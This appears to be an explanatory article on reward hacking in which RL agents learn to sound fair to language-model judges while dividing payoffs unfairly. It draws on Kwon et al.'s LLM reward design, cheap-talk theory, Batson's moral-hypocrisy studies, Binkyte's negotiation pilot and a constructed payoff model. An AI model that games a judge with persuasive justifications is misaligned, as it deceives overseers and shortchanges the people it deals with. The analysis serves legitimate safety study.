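# Agents that exploit prosocial language-model judges by sounding cooperative

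## How a language model can score a game-playing agent

A language-model judge is a language model that reads a record of behaviour and returns a score. Developers can use the score to grade a system or to train it, in which case the system changes in whatever direction raises the score. Some judges are prosocial, meaning that they give higher scores to behaviour they rate as fair, cooperative or considerate. If an agent is learning to play a bargaining game and can talk as well as move, it can earn a high score from a prosocial judge by dividing things fairly, but it may also be able to earn one by dividing them unfairly and describing the division in favourable terms.

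### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent (the learner being scored or trained) observes a situation, picks a move and receives a number called the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent's weights so that moves followed by high reward become more likely. One run through the task is called an episode, and training usually takes hundreds or thousands of episodes.

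The usual formal description of the agent's task is a Markov decision process $\langle S, A, p, R, \gamma\rangle$. $S$ is the set of situations, $A$ the set of moves, $p$ the probability that a given move leads from one situation to another, $R$ the function that assigns a reward to each move in each situation, and $\gamma$ a discount that makes later rewards count for less. The designer has to express everything they want through $R$. This is easy for chess, because the rules determine who won. But nobody knows how to write a formula for "negotiate considerately", so designers use a proxy reward, a signal that stands in for what they want and can differ from it.

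One of the oldest training rules, REINFORCE, shows how little the agent learns about the designer's intentions. In its simplest form it changes the weights $\theta$ after each episode as follows:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \, r \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau)$$

The term $\pi_\theta(\tau)$ is the probability that an agent with weights $\theta$ makes the sequence of moves $\tau$ that it has just made, $r$ is the reward, and $\alpha$ is a small step size. The rule makes that sequence more likely in proportion to $r$. It has no term for why $r$ was high, so the sequence becomes more likely whether the agent behaved well and the judge noticed or the agent behaved badly and the judge missed it.

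### The ultimatum game and the prisoner's dilemma

In the ultimatum game, a proposer receives a sum of money, say $10, and offers part of it to a responder. Both take their shares if the responder accepts, and neither gets anything if the responder refuses. A player's payoff is what it receives under the rules of the game, which is separate from any score a judge gives. Human proposers typically offer around 40% of the sum, and human responders often refuse offers below 30%. By contrast, a responder who cares only about money should accept any positive offer, and a proposer who expects this should offer next to nothing.

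The size of an offer in the ultimatum game is a convenient measure of fairness, and researchers now run the game on language models too. *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) compared ten models with human proposers. Four of the models were consistently more generous than the humans. Only five offered more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game, a variant in which the other player can't refuse. The study tested the models as players, so its results don't show how the same models would judge someone else's offer. But models whose offers differ this much may well differ in which offers they would judge fair.

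The prisoner's dilemma gives each of two players a choice between cooperating and defecting, that is, taking the selfish move. New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's Dilemma* sets out the payoffs in points, with the row player's payoff first:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns a player 5 points instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Each player therefore does better by defecting whatever the other does, but if both defect, they get 1 point each when they could have had 3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the general condition as $T > R > P > S$, where $T$ is the temptation to defect on a cooperator (5 in the table), $R$ the payoff for mutual cooperation (3), $P$ the payoff for mutual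 defection (1) and $S$ the payoff of a lone cooperator (0). A social dilemma is a game in which each player gains by acting selfishly, but all do worse if everyone does.

When a game is repeated, a player can use its current move to reward or punish what the other did earlier. Over ten rounds with the payoffs in the table, a player who always defects earns 50 points against an unconditional cooperator, who cooperates whatever happens and earns nothing. The same defector earns only 14 points against a player who starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move, because it gets 5 points in the first round and 1 point in each of the other nine. It would have earned 30 by cooperating throughout. Copying the opponent's last move is a simple kind of reciprocity, which means cooperating with those who cooperate and withdrawing cooperation from those who don't. The defector's 50 points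 against the unconditional cooperator are an example of exploitation, which means gaining payoff at the expense of another player who cooperates or believes what it is told.

Experimenters often let the players exchange messages before they move. Economists call such messages cheap talk when they are free to send and not binding. A promise to cooperate doesn't change the payoffs in the table, so the player who made it still earns more by defecting. The promise can benefit that player only by changing what someone else does, whether that is the other player or a judge.

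### A language model in place of the reward function

*Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea of using a prompted language model as the reward function for agents in such games. The method is meant to make it easier to specify what different people want from an agent that negotiates for them. A working mother fighting for a living wage may want a stubborn agent, while a new employee who hopes to get on well with the company may want a more flexible one. Writing a reward formula for each would be hard, and collecting thousands of labelled examples for each would be expensive. With a language model, users only need to describe what they want in a few sentences or give a few examples.

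The method builds a prompt from four pieces of text:

1. a description of the task, for instance that Alice and Bob are negotiating how to split some books, hats and balls;
2. the user's objective, given as a description or as a handful of examples with verdicts;
3. a record of the episode that the agent has just played;
4. a question, such as whether Alice is a versatile negotiator.

The language model answers in text. A small hand-written program, the parser, looks for "Yes" or "No" in the answer and turns it into 1 or 0. That number is the reward. The training algorithm updates the agent's weights with it, the agent plays another episode, a second parser turns the new episode into text, and the cycle repeats. If an answer contains neither word, the episode drops out of training. In symbols, the reward for move $a$ in situation $s$ is

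$$r = g\big(\mathrm{LLM}(\rho_1, \rho_2, f(s,a), \rho_4)\big)$$

where $\rho_1$, $\rho_2$ and $\rho_4$ are the task description, the objective and the question, $f$ is the parser that writes up the episode and $g$ the parser that reads the answer. The user writes the objective once, before training starts, so the record produced by $f$ is the only part of the prompt that the agent's behaviour can change.

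The judge was text-davinci-002, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 from 2022. It is obsolete by current standards and its accuracy figures are outdated, but they are still useful for seeing how the method works and where it worked less well.

Kwon and colleagues measured labelling accuracy and agent accuracy. Labelling accuracy is the share of the judge's verdicts that match a "true" reward, a formula that the experimenters wrote but did not show the judge. Agent accuracy is the share of the trained agent's behaviour that satisfies the same formula. They compared the judge with a small supervised model trained on the same examples or, in the matrix games, with the same language model given no objective in its prompt. They also trained agents directly on the true reward.

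| Task | Judge's labelling accuracy | Baseline's labelling accuracy | Accuracy of agent trained on the judge | Accuracy of agent trained on the baseline | Accuracy of agent trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum game | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Matrix games | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.88 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| DealOrNoDeal | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.84 |

In the ultimatum game, the agent played the responder and learned which offers to refuse. The experimenters invented users with different preferences. Some refuse anything under 30% or 60% of the sum, some refuse anything under $10 or $100, and one refuses every split except an exact half. In one example from the prompt, which Kwon and colleagues print in full, the proposer keeps $9.78 out of $10 and the responder refuses the remaining 22 cents. The prompt defines a desirable outcome as one where the responder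 punishes selfish behaviour, and it labels this example "Yes".

With ten such examples, the language model and the small supervised model did about equally well. With a single example and a short explanation, the language model stayed accurate and the supervised model got worse. When the experimenters deleted the explanation, the judge's labelling accuracy fell by about 32 points on average and the agent's accuracy by about 29. The explanation nearly states the rule, since it notes that 22 cents is less than $3, and $3 is 30% of $10. The user wrote it before training, and the agent had no way to explain anything. Still, the result means that one sentence of reasoning in the prompt could change many of this judge's verdicts, which matters more once an agent can add its own sentences to the prompt.

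**Matrix games** are one-shot games with a payoff table for two players. The four games included the prisoner's dilemma. The prompts named a well-known objective without giving examples, and the language model had to define it and then pick the outcomes that met it. The four objectives were total welfare (the largest sum of payoffs), equality (equal payoffs), Rawlsian fairness (the largest payoff for whoever gets least) and Pareto-optimality (no player could gain without the other losing).

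All four criteria sound reasonable, but they select different outcomes in the prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs in the table above, total welfare and Rawlsian fairness select only mutual cooperation. Equality selects both mutual cooperation and mutual defection, because the players score the same in each. Pareto-optimality rules out only mutual defection, so a judge that applied it perfectly would give full marks to an agent that defects on a cooperator and gets 5 points while the other player gets 0. A designer who asks for a "fair" or "good" outcome without specifying a criterion leaves the judge to choose one.

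The judge scored 0.61 and the agent 0.88 because the judge was graded more strictly. It got zero for a game if it listed even one wrong outcome, whereas the agent had to find only one right outcome. Agents reached perfect accuracy for total welfare and equality, and 75% for the other two objectives. The judge also seems to have relied on memorization. When the experimenters shuffled which payoffs went with which moves, its lead over the version with no stated objective shrank from 48 points to 36. Kwon and colleagues suspect that GPT-3's training data included these famous games with their payoffs in the usual places.

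The agent's four possible actions in this task were the four joint outcomes, so it moved for both players at once. It had no opponent and no temptation to act selfishly. It learned to select mutual cooperation, which shows that the reward reached it correctly but very little about how a player who could gain by acting selfishly would behave.

In DealOrNoDeal, a negotiation task, two players divide a set of books, hats and balls. Each player has private values for the items and can earn at most 10 points, but both get nothing if they fail to agree. The agent, Alice, learned first from records of human negotiations and then by REINFORCE against a fixed partner, Bob. The judge received three example negotiations for each style, each with a verdict and a short reason, but no definition of the style. The table gives the definitions the experimenters used for checking, Alice's average advantage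 (her points minus Bob's) and the share of negotiations that ended in a deal.

| Style | Definition used for checking | Alice's advantage | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versatile | never makes the same proposal twice | +0.17 | 98% |
| Push-over | gets fewer points than Bob | −2.95 | 100% |
| Competitive | gets more points than Bob | +2.92 | 88% |
| Stubborn | repeats the same proposal | +1.36 | 82% |

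The push-over and competitive agents played the same game against the same partner. Only the objective in the judge's prompt differed, and that changed the average advantage by almost six points. Kwon and colleagues print two negotiations over the same items that show the difference. In both, the agent, Alice, opens by asking for the book and all three balls, and her partner, Bob, replies by asking for the book and the hat. The push-over agent agrees and loses 3 to 10. The competitive agent insists on the hat and the balls, Bob gives in, and the agent wins 10 to 3.

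The push-over agent gives away points that it could have kept. Its reward was only the judge's 1 or 0 and did not include its own payoff. An agent rewarded only by a judge's verdict has no built-in incentive to keep points for itself. Whether it ends up taking the larger share depends on what the judge approves and what else the designer adds to the reward.

Training for the versatile style went badly because Alice did not meet the definition in an average of 70% of the training negotiations, so the reward was mostly zeros and gave her little to learn from. How well the agents learned also depended on how accurately the judge labelled the negotiations. When Kwon and colleagues swapped in GPT-2, a much smaller model, labelling accuracy dropped by an average of 15% and agent accuracy by 49%.

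Ten people also tried the method. Each chose a style, picked three example negotiations and explained their verdicts. Four of them chose styles such as polite, considerate, compromising or push-over, so their judges were early examples of prosocial judges. On a scale from 1 to 5, the users rated agents trained for their chosen style at 3.72 on average and agents trained for its opposite at 1.56. The difference is clear, but the study was very small. The ratings measure how the negotiations looked to the users, and the study does not report what the considerate agents earned.

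### Outcome, dialogue and justification

Kwon and colleagues let the designer choose what the episode record describes, such as the final state, the final action or the whole course of play. If the agent can talk, this choice determines whether what it says can affect its score.

A judge may see only the outcome of a game. In the ultimatum game, the judge saw a split and whether the responder accepted it. In the matrix games, it saw a list of possible outcomes. For both tasks, the experimenters collected the judge's verdicts in advance to reduce the number of queries, then trained the agents on the stored verdicts. The agents could not persuade the judge because its verdicts were fixed before training. More generally, when the judge sees only the outcome, an agent's words can affect the score only by changing what the other player does.

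An agent's words can still earn it a large reward when they count only through their effect on the counterparty. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter language model that learned to negotiate from economic rewards that a program can check, with no judge's opinion involved. During training, it progressed from naive bargaining to skilled persuasion, and it earned more than twice the reward of far larger systems, including gpt-5.4-high-reasoning.

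A judge may also see the dialogue, as in DealOrNoDeal, where the record listed every offer and then the points. Two of the four styles depended only on the offers, so Alice could split the items the same way and count as either versatile or stubborn, depending on how she got there. The conversation could therefore change the score even when the payoffs stayed fixed. But because free text tends to degenerate in training, the agents chose among five coded acts (propose, insist, agree, disagree, end) instead of writing English, so they could not call their offers generous.

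The judge may also see the agent's justification, which is the reason the agent gives for its move, addressed to the other player or to the judge. None of the agents in *Reward Design with Language Models* could give one, but agents that are themselves language models can. A designer may have good reason to show it to the judge, since the same move can come from spite, a mistake or a sensible worry about being cheated. But a justification need not have any effect on the game. Suppose a proposer keeps $8 of $10. A judge that sees only the outcome scores the $8 to $2 split. If the judge also sees a paragraph from the proposer about mutual respect and its special responsibilities, and that paragraph changes the score from 0 to 1, training will reinforce the paragraph.

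Some uses of language models in reward design don't let agents gain reward by sounding cooperative. Baek, Park and colleagues (2025) note that several studies have used language models to generate rewards for game agents and robots, and their own system uses a model to produce reward functions for training agents that generate game content. In some of this work, the model writes code that computes the reward from the state of the game. This code can be wrong in many ways, but a well-phrased excuse doesn't affect the reward unless the code is designed to process excuses.

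### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward without achieving, or while harming, what it stands for. The versatile negotiator makes a handy example. The designer wants flexibility, and the check is that Alice never makes the same proposal twice. An agent that makes one offer and then agrees to whatever Bob says next passes every time. It hasn't been flexible, it has simply stopped negotiating. (This is an illustration; the versatile agents in the experiment did not do it as a rule, or Bob would have come out well ahead.)

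Kwon and colleagues cite reward hacking as one reason hand-written reward functions are hard to get right, and they hoped language models would help by making it easier for people to state what they want. Their results offer some support: agents that learned DealOrNoDeal from the judge came within four points of those that learned it from the true reward. But those agents trained on only 250 negotiation set-ups, once through, with five coded acts to choose from, so they had little opportunity to find things the judge would wrongly approve. An agent that writes free text can try far more messages. Whether it finds any worth sending depends on how much a fair-sounding message adds to its score and how much payoff it would lose by accepting a fair division.

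## When sounding fair pays more than being fair

An agent rewarded only by a prosocial judge, like the push-over negotiator that Kwon and colleagues trained, has no separate incentive to keep the larger share. As long as the judge gives an equal split the highest score, the agent can do no better than to split equally, and it doesn't need a clever explanation to earn that score.

The worry about agents that talk fairly and act selfishly applies only if something in the training favours selfish moves. That could be a payoff term in the reward, a judge that gives marks for material gain, or a judge whose mistakes happen to favour selfish outcomes.

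### Where the selfish pressure comes from

A designer may include the payoff in the agent's reward on purpose. Someone who sends an agent to negotiate a salary may want it to be considerate, but they also want a decent salary, and an agent that gives in easily won't get them one. The obvious fix is to reward the agent with $w$ times the payoff plus $1 - w$ times the judge's score. The weight $w$ then determines how much extra payoff the agent needs before it will accept a lower score from the judge.

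The reward can still depend on the agent's payoff even if the formula has no separate term for it. A designer may ask the judge to rate several things, including whether the agent achieved its goal. In SOTOPIA, a test of social skills, the judge rates goal completion and material benefit alongside relationships. If training uses the average of five marks and one of them tracks material gain, the effect is roughly that of a weighted sum with $w = 0.2$. But the judge has to infer the gain from the transcript, so an agent might also raise that mark by claiming a success it hasn't had.

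Judge errors can favour selfish play even when nobody meant to reward the agent's own gain. Random errors slow learning but mostly cancel out over many episodes, while errors that depend on what the agent does don't cancel out. If a judge reliably scores some selfish division above a fair one, training will push the agent towards the selfish division, and the agent will get the larger share as a by-product.

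Nobody knows how often judges make such errors in general, but there is some reason to doubt that they always understand the games. In *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023) had crowdworkers and a language model check whether written scenarios had the structure of a given game. For the prisoner's dilemma, the checkers accepted up to 85% of the scenarios that didn't fit. The language models in that study belong to the GPT-3 generation, and recognising a game is a different task from scoring a player's conduct. Still, a judge that can't identify who gains by defecting will have trouble identifying which player was selfish. Its mistakes could just as well penalise selfish players as reward them, so the study is evidence that errors happen, but not that they favour selfish players.

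### A constructed example

The following example is constructed, and its numbers come from no experiment. An agent divides 10 units with another player who has to accept the division. The agent keeps $x$ units, where $x$ is anything from 5 to 10. Fairness is

$$F = 2 - \frac{x}{5}$$

which is 1 for an equal split and 0 if the agent keeps everything. If the agent says nothing, the judge's score is $F$. If the agent adds a fair-sounding justification, the score is $F + s(1 - F)$, where $s$ is the share of the unfairness that the words excuse. At $s = 0$ the judge ignores the words, and at $s = 1$ it gives full marks to any division that comes with a good enough speech. The reward mixes payoff and score:

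$$R = w\,\frac{x}{10} + (1 - w)\big[F + s(1 - F)\big]$$

with $s = 0$ for a silent agent. Take $w = 0.5$ and $s = 0.6$.

| What the agent does | Payoff part | Judge's score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splits equally | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Keeps everything, says nothing | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.50 |
| Keeps everything, adds a justification | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.80 |

In this example, a greedy split earns less total reward than an equal split unless the agent justifies it. With a justification, the greedy split earns 0.80 against 0.75 for the equal split, even though the judge's own score falls from 1.0 to 0.6. A designer who watched only the total reward might mistake the increase for progress.

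The general condition follows from what one more unit is worth to an agent that justifies itself. Keeping it adds $w/10$ to the payoff part of the reward. It also lowers $F$ by $1/5$, but the words excuse a share $s$ of that, so the loss on the judge's side is $(1-w)(1-s)/5$. Keeping more pays whenever

$$\frac{w}{10} > \frac{(1-w)(1-s)}{5}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad s > 1 - \frac{w}{2(1-w)}$$

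Neither side of the inequality depends on $x$, so if the first extra unit is worth taking, all of them are. The agent should therefore keep either exactly half or everything.

| Weight on payoff, $w$ | Share the words must excuse before keeping everything pays |
|---|---|
| 0 | more than 1, which is impossible |
| 0.1 | more than 0.94 |
| 0.2 | more than 0.88 |
| 0.4 | more than 0.67 |
| 0.5 | more than 0.50 |
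| 0.6 | more than 0.25 |
| above 2/3 | none: keeping everything pays even in silence |

At $w = 0$ the reward is just the judge's score, which can be rewritten as $1 - (1-s)(1-F)$. That equals 1 for an equal split and can never be higher, so selfish play never wins. The most it can do is tie, and only if $s = 1$, when every division with a speech attached gets full marks and training has no reason to move the agent in either direction. (This relies on the equal split getting full marks. A judge with the selfish-leaning errors described above breaks that assumption.)

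At the other end of the table, an agent with $w$ above 2/3 takes everything whether or not anyone believes its excuses. What the agent says affects the outcome only at intermediate values of $w$, where the designer has given payoff some weight but thinks the judge limits its influence.

Whether training finds the higher-reward combination of an unfair split and a fair-sounding justification depends on how the agent starts out. With $w = 0.5$ and $s = 0.6$, every extra unit that a silent agent keeps lowers its reward by 0.05. Adding a justification to an equal split changes nothing, because there is no unfairness to excuse. An agent that starts out fair and silent would therefore have to try both changes at once to see any benefit. But language models tend to explain themselves without being asked. For an agent that already gives fair-sounding reasons, each extra unit raises the reward by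 0.01, so it can move in small steps from an equal split to keeping everything. These increases are small enough that noise in the judge's verdicts could hide them for a long time.

The all-or-nothing result comes from treating $s$ as constant, which is probably wrong for most judges. A few kind words might fully excuse a 60–40 split but do nothing for an agent that keeps everything. Suppose instead that $s$ always equals $F$, so it shrinks as the agent gets greedier. With $w = 0.5$, the agent then does best by keeping 6.25 units and justifying it, for a reward of about 0.78. This leaves the other player 37.5%, which is close to what human proposers typically offer in the ultimatum game, so a designer looking for blatant greed would see nothing unusual.

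### When costless words carry information

A judge could avoid all this by setting $s$ to zero and ignoring whatever the agent says, but it would often lose information. Economists have a theory of when words carry information even though saying them takes no effort and commits nobody to anything.

Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, explain it with a company, Rayco, that wants to hire Sally. Rayco has a demanding job, which suits someone of high ability, and an undemanding one, which suits someone of low ability. Sally knows her ability, but Rayco thinks high and low are equally likely. In the table, Sally's payoff comes first and Rayco's second.

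| | Demanding job | Undemanding job |
|---|---|---|
| High ability | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Low ability, if the demanding job would stress her | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |
| Low ability, if she would like the demanding job anyway | 2, 0 | 1, 3 |

If Sally would find the demanding job stressful with low ability, she has no reason to lie. She tells Rayco her ability, Rayco believes her, and both are better off. If she would want the demanding job even with low ability, perhaps because it pays more, she'll claim high ability whether or not she has it. Rayco then learns nothing from the claim and gives her the undemanding job, which is the better choice for Rayco when high and low ability are equally likely.

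Farrell and Rabin call a message self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when it's true but not when it's false. Sally's claim "My ability is high" is self-signalling if the demanding job would stress her when her ability is low, but not if she wants that job whatever her ability.

In many real cases, the speaker's and listener's interests partly agree. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that the speaker can then get a vague message across but not a precise one. Suppose Sally's ability is a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and she would like Rayco to think it is higher than it is by an amount $b$. If Rayco took precise claims at face value, she would add $b$. If Rayco subtracted $b$ to correct for this, she would add $2b$. But if she can only say which of a few broad bands she belongs to, claiming the next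 band up may exaggerate her ability so much that she would rather name the true one.

Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, part of an MIT course, derives where the bands must end when both sides' losses grow with the square of the error. Each boundary $\theta$ follows from the two before it:

$$\theta_{n+1} = 2\theta_n - \theta_{n-1} + 4b$$

With $b = 0.1$ there is room for two bands, from 0 to 0.3 and from 0.3 to 1. Rayco responds to "low" as if Sally's ability were 0.15 and to "high" as if it were 0.65, the middle of each band. If her ability is 0.25, she would like Rayco to think it is 0.35. Because 0.35 is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, she truthfully says "low". With $b = 0.05$ there is room for three bands. At $b = 0.25$ or more there is room for only one, and Rayco learns nothing from her message.

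Promises have to pass another test because the speaker still has to act on them. Farrell and Rabin call a message self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it. In the prisoner's dilemma, "I will cooperate" fails both tests. A player wants the other to believe it whether or not she plans to cooperate, and being believed gives her no reason to do so.

The stag hunt is a more hopeful case. Two hunters get 9 each if both hunt stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts stag, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 8. "I plan to hunt stag" is self-committing, because a hunter who expects the other to hunt stag does best by hunting stag too. It isn't self-signalling, because a hunter who secretly plans to hunt rabbits also wants the other to hunt stag, since that pays 8 instead of 7. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued that the message is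 therefore worthless. Farrell and Rabin acknowledge the strength of this argument but suspect that talking would help a good deal anyway.

An agent that justifies itself to a judge is usually like the Sally who wants the demanding job whatever her ability, because it wants a high score whether or not its justification is true. The judge can see that the agent kept 8 of 10 units, but it can't check the justification, which is about whether the agent really needed them more or really expected the other player to cheat. Wolitzky gives this situation, where a sender always wants the receiver to choose 1 over 0, as one in which no equilibrium message carries information. A judge that reasoned like the receivers in the theory would notice that greedy and needy agents both plead need, and would set $s$ to zero.

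Wolitzky describes one exception, in which a seller with two goods cares only about making a sale. The seller can still say truthfully which is better, because either answer helps equally, and this raises the chance of a sale to a buyer with an unknown outside option from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, a judge might safely believe an agent about things that don't affect its score, such as which of two equally fair splits it had in mind, but that doesn't help much in deciding whether the agent was fair.

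A real language-model judge may be nothing like the receivers in the theory, who know what the speaker wants and adjust to it. According to Farrell and Rabin, people do something similar. They start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?" A judge with fixed weights and a fixed prompt might reason this way too, but it can't learn from thousands of episodes that every agent has started to plead need. It is in effect committed to a rule before the agent chooses its words. Wolitzky points out that such commitment can help a receiver by making more outcomes possible, but that assumes the receiver chooses the rule well, and committing to $s = 0.6$ gives the agent an opening to exploit.

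The designer can also make some of the agent's claims checkable. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from cheap talk to verifiable disclosure, where a speaker can withhold facts but can't lie about them. A judge with the payoff record can check "I offered you half" and should mark the agent down if that is false, but it can't check "I wanted this to work for both of us".

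### People who appear fair and keep more

Psychologists have looked for this pattern in people. In *Moral Hypocrisy*, Batson and Collins (2011) distinguish moral integrity, the ultimate goal of being moral, from moral hypocrisy, the goal of appearing moral while avoiding, if possible, the sacrifices that being moral requires. The two motives produce the same behaviour when being moral is the only way to appear moral. To separate them, an experimenter has to offer a way to appear moral with less sacrifice.

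*In a Very Different Voice* reports experiments in which the psychologist Daniel Batson had participants assign themselves and another person to two tasks, one with positive consequences and one that was dull. When the instructions didn't mention morality, 16 of 20 participants took the better task, and only 1 of the 20 said afterwards that this had been the moral thing to do. In a second study, the experimenters suggested flipping a coin. Ten of 20 participants flipped it, and 9 of those 10 got the better task. A fair coin would give at least 9 of 10 flippers the better task about 1% of the time. In a third study, participants could let the experimenter decide, and they were significantly more likely to accept the decision when it gave them the better task.

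The coin left the division as selfish as before but made it look better, roughly as a justification does for the agent in the constructed example. It also seems to have made the choice look better to the participants themselves, who rated taking the better task as more moral if they had flipped the coin first. In *Moral hypocrisy*, Batson, Thompson and Chen tested whether the honest winners of the toss had pulled up the average rating and found no support for that explanation.

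Batson, Thompson and colleagues (1999), in *Moral Hypocrisy*, labelled the coin so that participants could not fudge an ambiguous result by telling themselves that heads had meant the better task all along. The assignments did not become fairer. They did become fair when the experimenters made participants more self-aware, though a further study qualified that effect. These results don't show when participants decided to ignore a bad toss. Some may have planned to from the start, while others may have flipped in good faith, lost, and only then thought of a reason why the toss shouldn't count.

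Unlike the coin studies, the ultimatum game has a receiver who can reject the offer, so even a selfish proposer has an incentive to make an offer that appears fair, as Chan and colleagues note. To find out whether a fair offer reflects more than this incentive, experimenters have to change what the receiver can see or do.

In *Social value orientations and the strategic use of fairness in ultimatum bargaining*, Van Dijk, De Cremer and Handgraaf (2004) first sorted students by how they made nine choices about dividing points with a stranger. In one choice, students could give each person 500 points, take 560 and give the other 300, or take 500 and give the other 100. Students who mostly preferred equal, jointly high outcomes counted as prosocial, and those who mostly maximised their own points or their lead counted as proself.

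In the first experiment, 108 students in Maastricht all acted as proposers, each with 100 chips to divide. Van Dijk and colleagues could classify 103 of them, 65 as prosocial and 38 as proself. A chip was worth 0.10 guilders to the proposer and only 0.05 to the recipient, so dividing the money equally meant offering about 67 chips. Half the proposers learned that the recipient knew about the difference in value, and the other half learned that the recipient didn't.

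| Average chips offered out of 100 | Recipient knows the values | Recipient doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Prosocial proposers | 59.1 | 55.6 |
| Proself proposers | 57.9 | 43.5 |

The two groups made nearly the same offers when the recipient was informed, but the proself students offered about 14 fewer chips when the recipient was uninformed. Their average offer still looked fairly even in chips, but in money it left the recipient about 2.2 guilders and gave the proposer about 5.7. The prosocial students' offers fell only slightly, and the drop wasn't statistically significant. Even so, their 59 chips fell short of the 67 that would have equalised the money.

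A judge in the recipient's position sees the chips but not their values. If it scores equal numbers of chips highest, it will give full marks to a 50–50 split, in which the agent takes twice as much money as the other player, and lower marks to the 33–67 split that equalises the money. This judge would train an agent towards the unfair division even at $w = 0$. The agent wouldn't need persuasive language, because the judge can't see that the split is unfair.

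In their second experiment, van Dijk and colleagues told recipients everything and instead varied how much a refusal would reduce the payoffs. Chips were worth the same to both players. For some of the 160 students they could classify as proself or prosocial, a refusal destroyed the whole sum, as in the ordinary ultimatum game. For the others, it shrank both shares by only 10%. Proself students offered an average of 45.8 chips when a refusal would destroy the whole sum and 31.7 when it would shrink the shares by 10%. Prosocial students offered 48.4 and 44.8, and the drop was again not significant.

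The proself students expected recipients in the low-power condition to be unhappy with the offers. They rated recipients' likely satisfaction at 3.2 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 5.1 in the ordinary game, so they can't have told themselves that the other player wouldn't notice. They also didn't report wanting money more in one condition than in the other. Their aims seem to have stayed the same while looking unfair had milder consequences, which corresponds to a fixed $w$ and a weaker penalty from the judge.

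The comparison with trained agents has limits, mainly because their motives come from a different source. The proself students arrived with a preference for their own gain, which the experimenters measured. How strongly a trained agent favours its own payoff depends on its reward and what it learned in earlier training, so designers can't use the proportion of proself students (37% in Maastricht and 44% in the second experiment, in Leiden) to predict how many agents will behave like them. The students also made a single decision without practice and didn't have to write a justification for a judge, whereas an agent can try thousands of phrasings and keep the ones that score well.

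Some of the human results may not carry over to agents. Making Batson's participants self-aware worked because they had standards and disliked falling short of them. A designer can't count on an agent having such standards, and telling it to reflect on its values may only give it more material for its justification.

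## Tests that change the words and keep the outcome

The constructed example assumed that a fair-sounding justification excuses 60% of an unfair division. To estimate this share, $s$, for a real model, experimenters can show it the same division or actions several times, change only what the agent says, and measure how much the verdict changes.

### A negotiation pilot

Binkyte (2025), in *Interactional Fairness in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, ran this kind of test with a bargaining task. Interactional fairness is a term from organisational psychology for how people treat each other while making a decision, rather than who gets what. It consists of a respectful tone and an adequate explanation.

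GPT-4 played both agents. Agent A proposed a division of ten tokens. Agent B rated the proposal's tone and explanation from 1 to 5, then accepted or refused. Binkyte told Agent A to be respectful or dismissive and to give clear reasons or vague ones (or none), and framed the task as collaborative or competitive. With three possible divisions, that made 24 conditions, each run five times, for 120 runs. The table shows how many offers Agent B accepted.

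| Agent A's message | 5–5, collaborative (of 5) | 5–5, competitive (of 5) | 6–4, collaborative (of 5) | 6–4, competitive (of 5) | 7–3, both framings (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respectful, clear reasons | 5 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Respectful, poor reasons | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dismissive, clear reasons | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dismissive, poor reasons | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The division affected Agent B's decisions far more than the words did. Agent B accepted 33 of 40 equal splits, 3 of 40 offers of 6–4 and none of the 40 offers of 7–3. The words lowered acceptance of fair offers more than they raised acceptance of unfair ones. All seven refused equal splits came with a dismissive message.

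In the three unequal offers that were accepted, Agent A politely claimed to be doing more of the work. Binkyte's printed instructions for Agent B don't mention workloads, so Agent B probably couldn't check this. Equally polite 6–4 offers without clear reasons failed every time. If we treat the acceptance rate as a score, the reasons raised it from 0 to 0.6 at 6–4 and didn't change it at 7–3. This resembles the version of the constructed example in which words excuse less as the agent gets greedier. But the samples are so small that three acceptances in five are compatible with a true rate from about 15% to 95%, and ten refusals in a row with a true acceptance rate of up to about a quarter.

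Binkyte also fitted statistical models to the decisions. A decision tree gave the division an importance of 0.70 and tone 0.30 under the collaborative framing, and the division 0.67 and explanation 0.33 under the competitive framing. Binkyte concludes that tone matters more when agents collaborate and explanation more when they compete. The raw counts give this little support, since Agent B refused only two of ten rude equal splits under the collaborative framing but five of ten under the competitive one. A logistic regression for the collaborative runs gave coefficients of −1.58 for the division, 0.20 for the tone rating and 0.28 for the explanation rating. These ratings reflect the offer as well as the wording, because Agent B rated explanations lower when they came with worse offers. Respectful messages with clear reasons got 5.0 for explanation at 5–5 and about 4 at the unequal splits.

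Agent B was also a recipient of offers, not a judge. It may have refused 6–4 to get more tokens, whereas a judge has no tokens to gain. It was also instructed to assess the tone and the justification, so some of the effect is instruction-following. This instruction-following would also occur in a prosocial judge whose prompt calls for considerate communication.

### Judges that read an agent's reasoning

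*Gaming the Judge* (2026) reports a much larger test with actual judges, though it uses web tasks such as booking and shopping. Each agent writes out its reasoning before each click. The judge reads that reasoning along with the actions and screenshots, then decides whether the agent completed the task.

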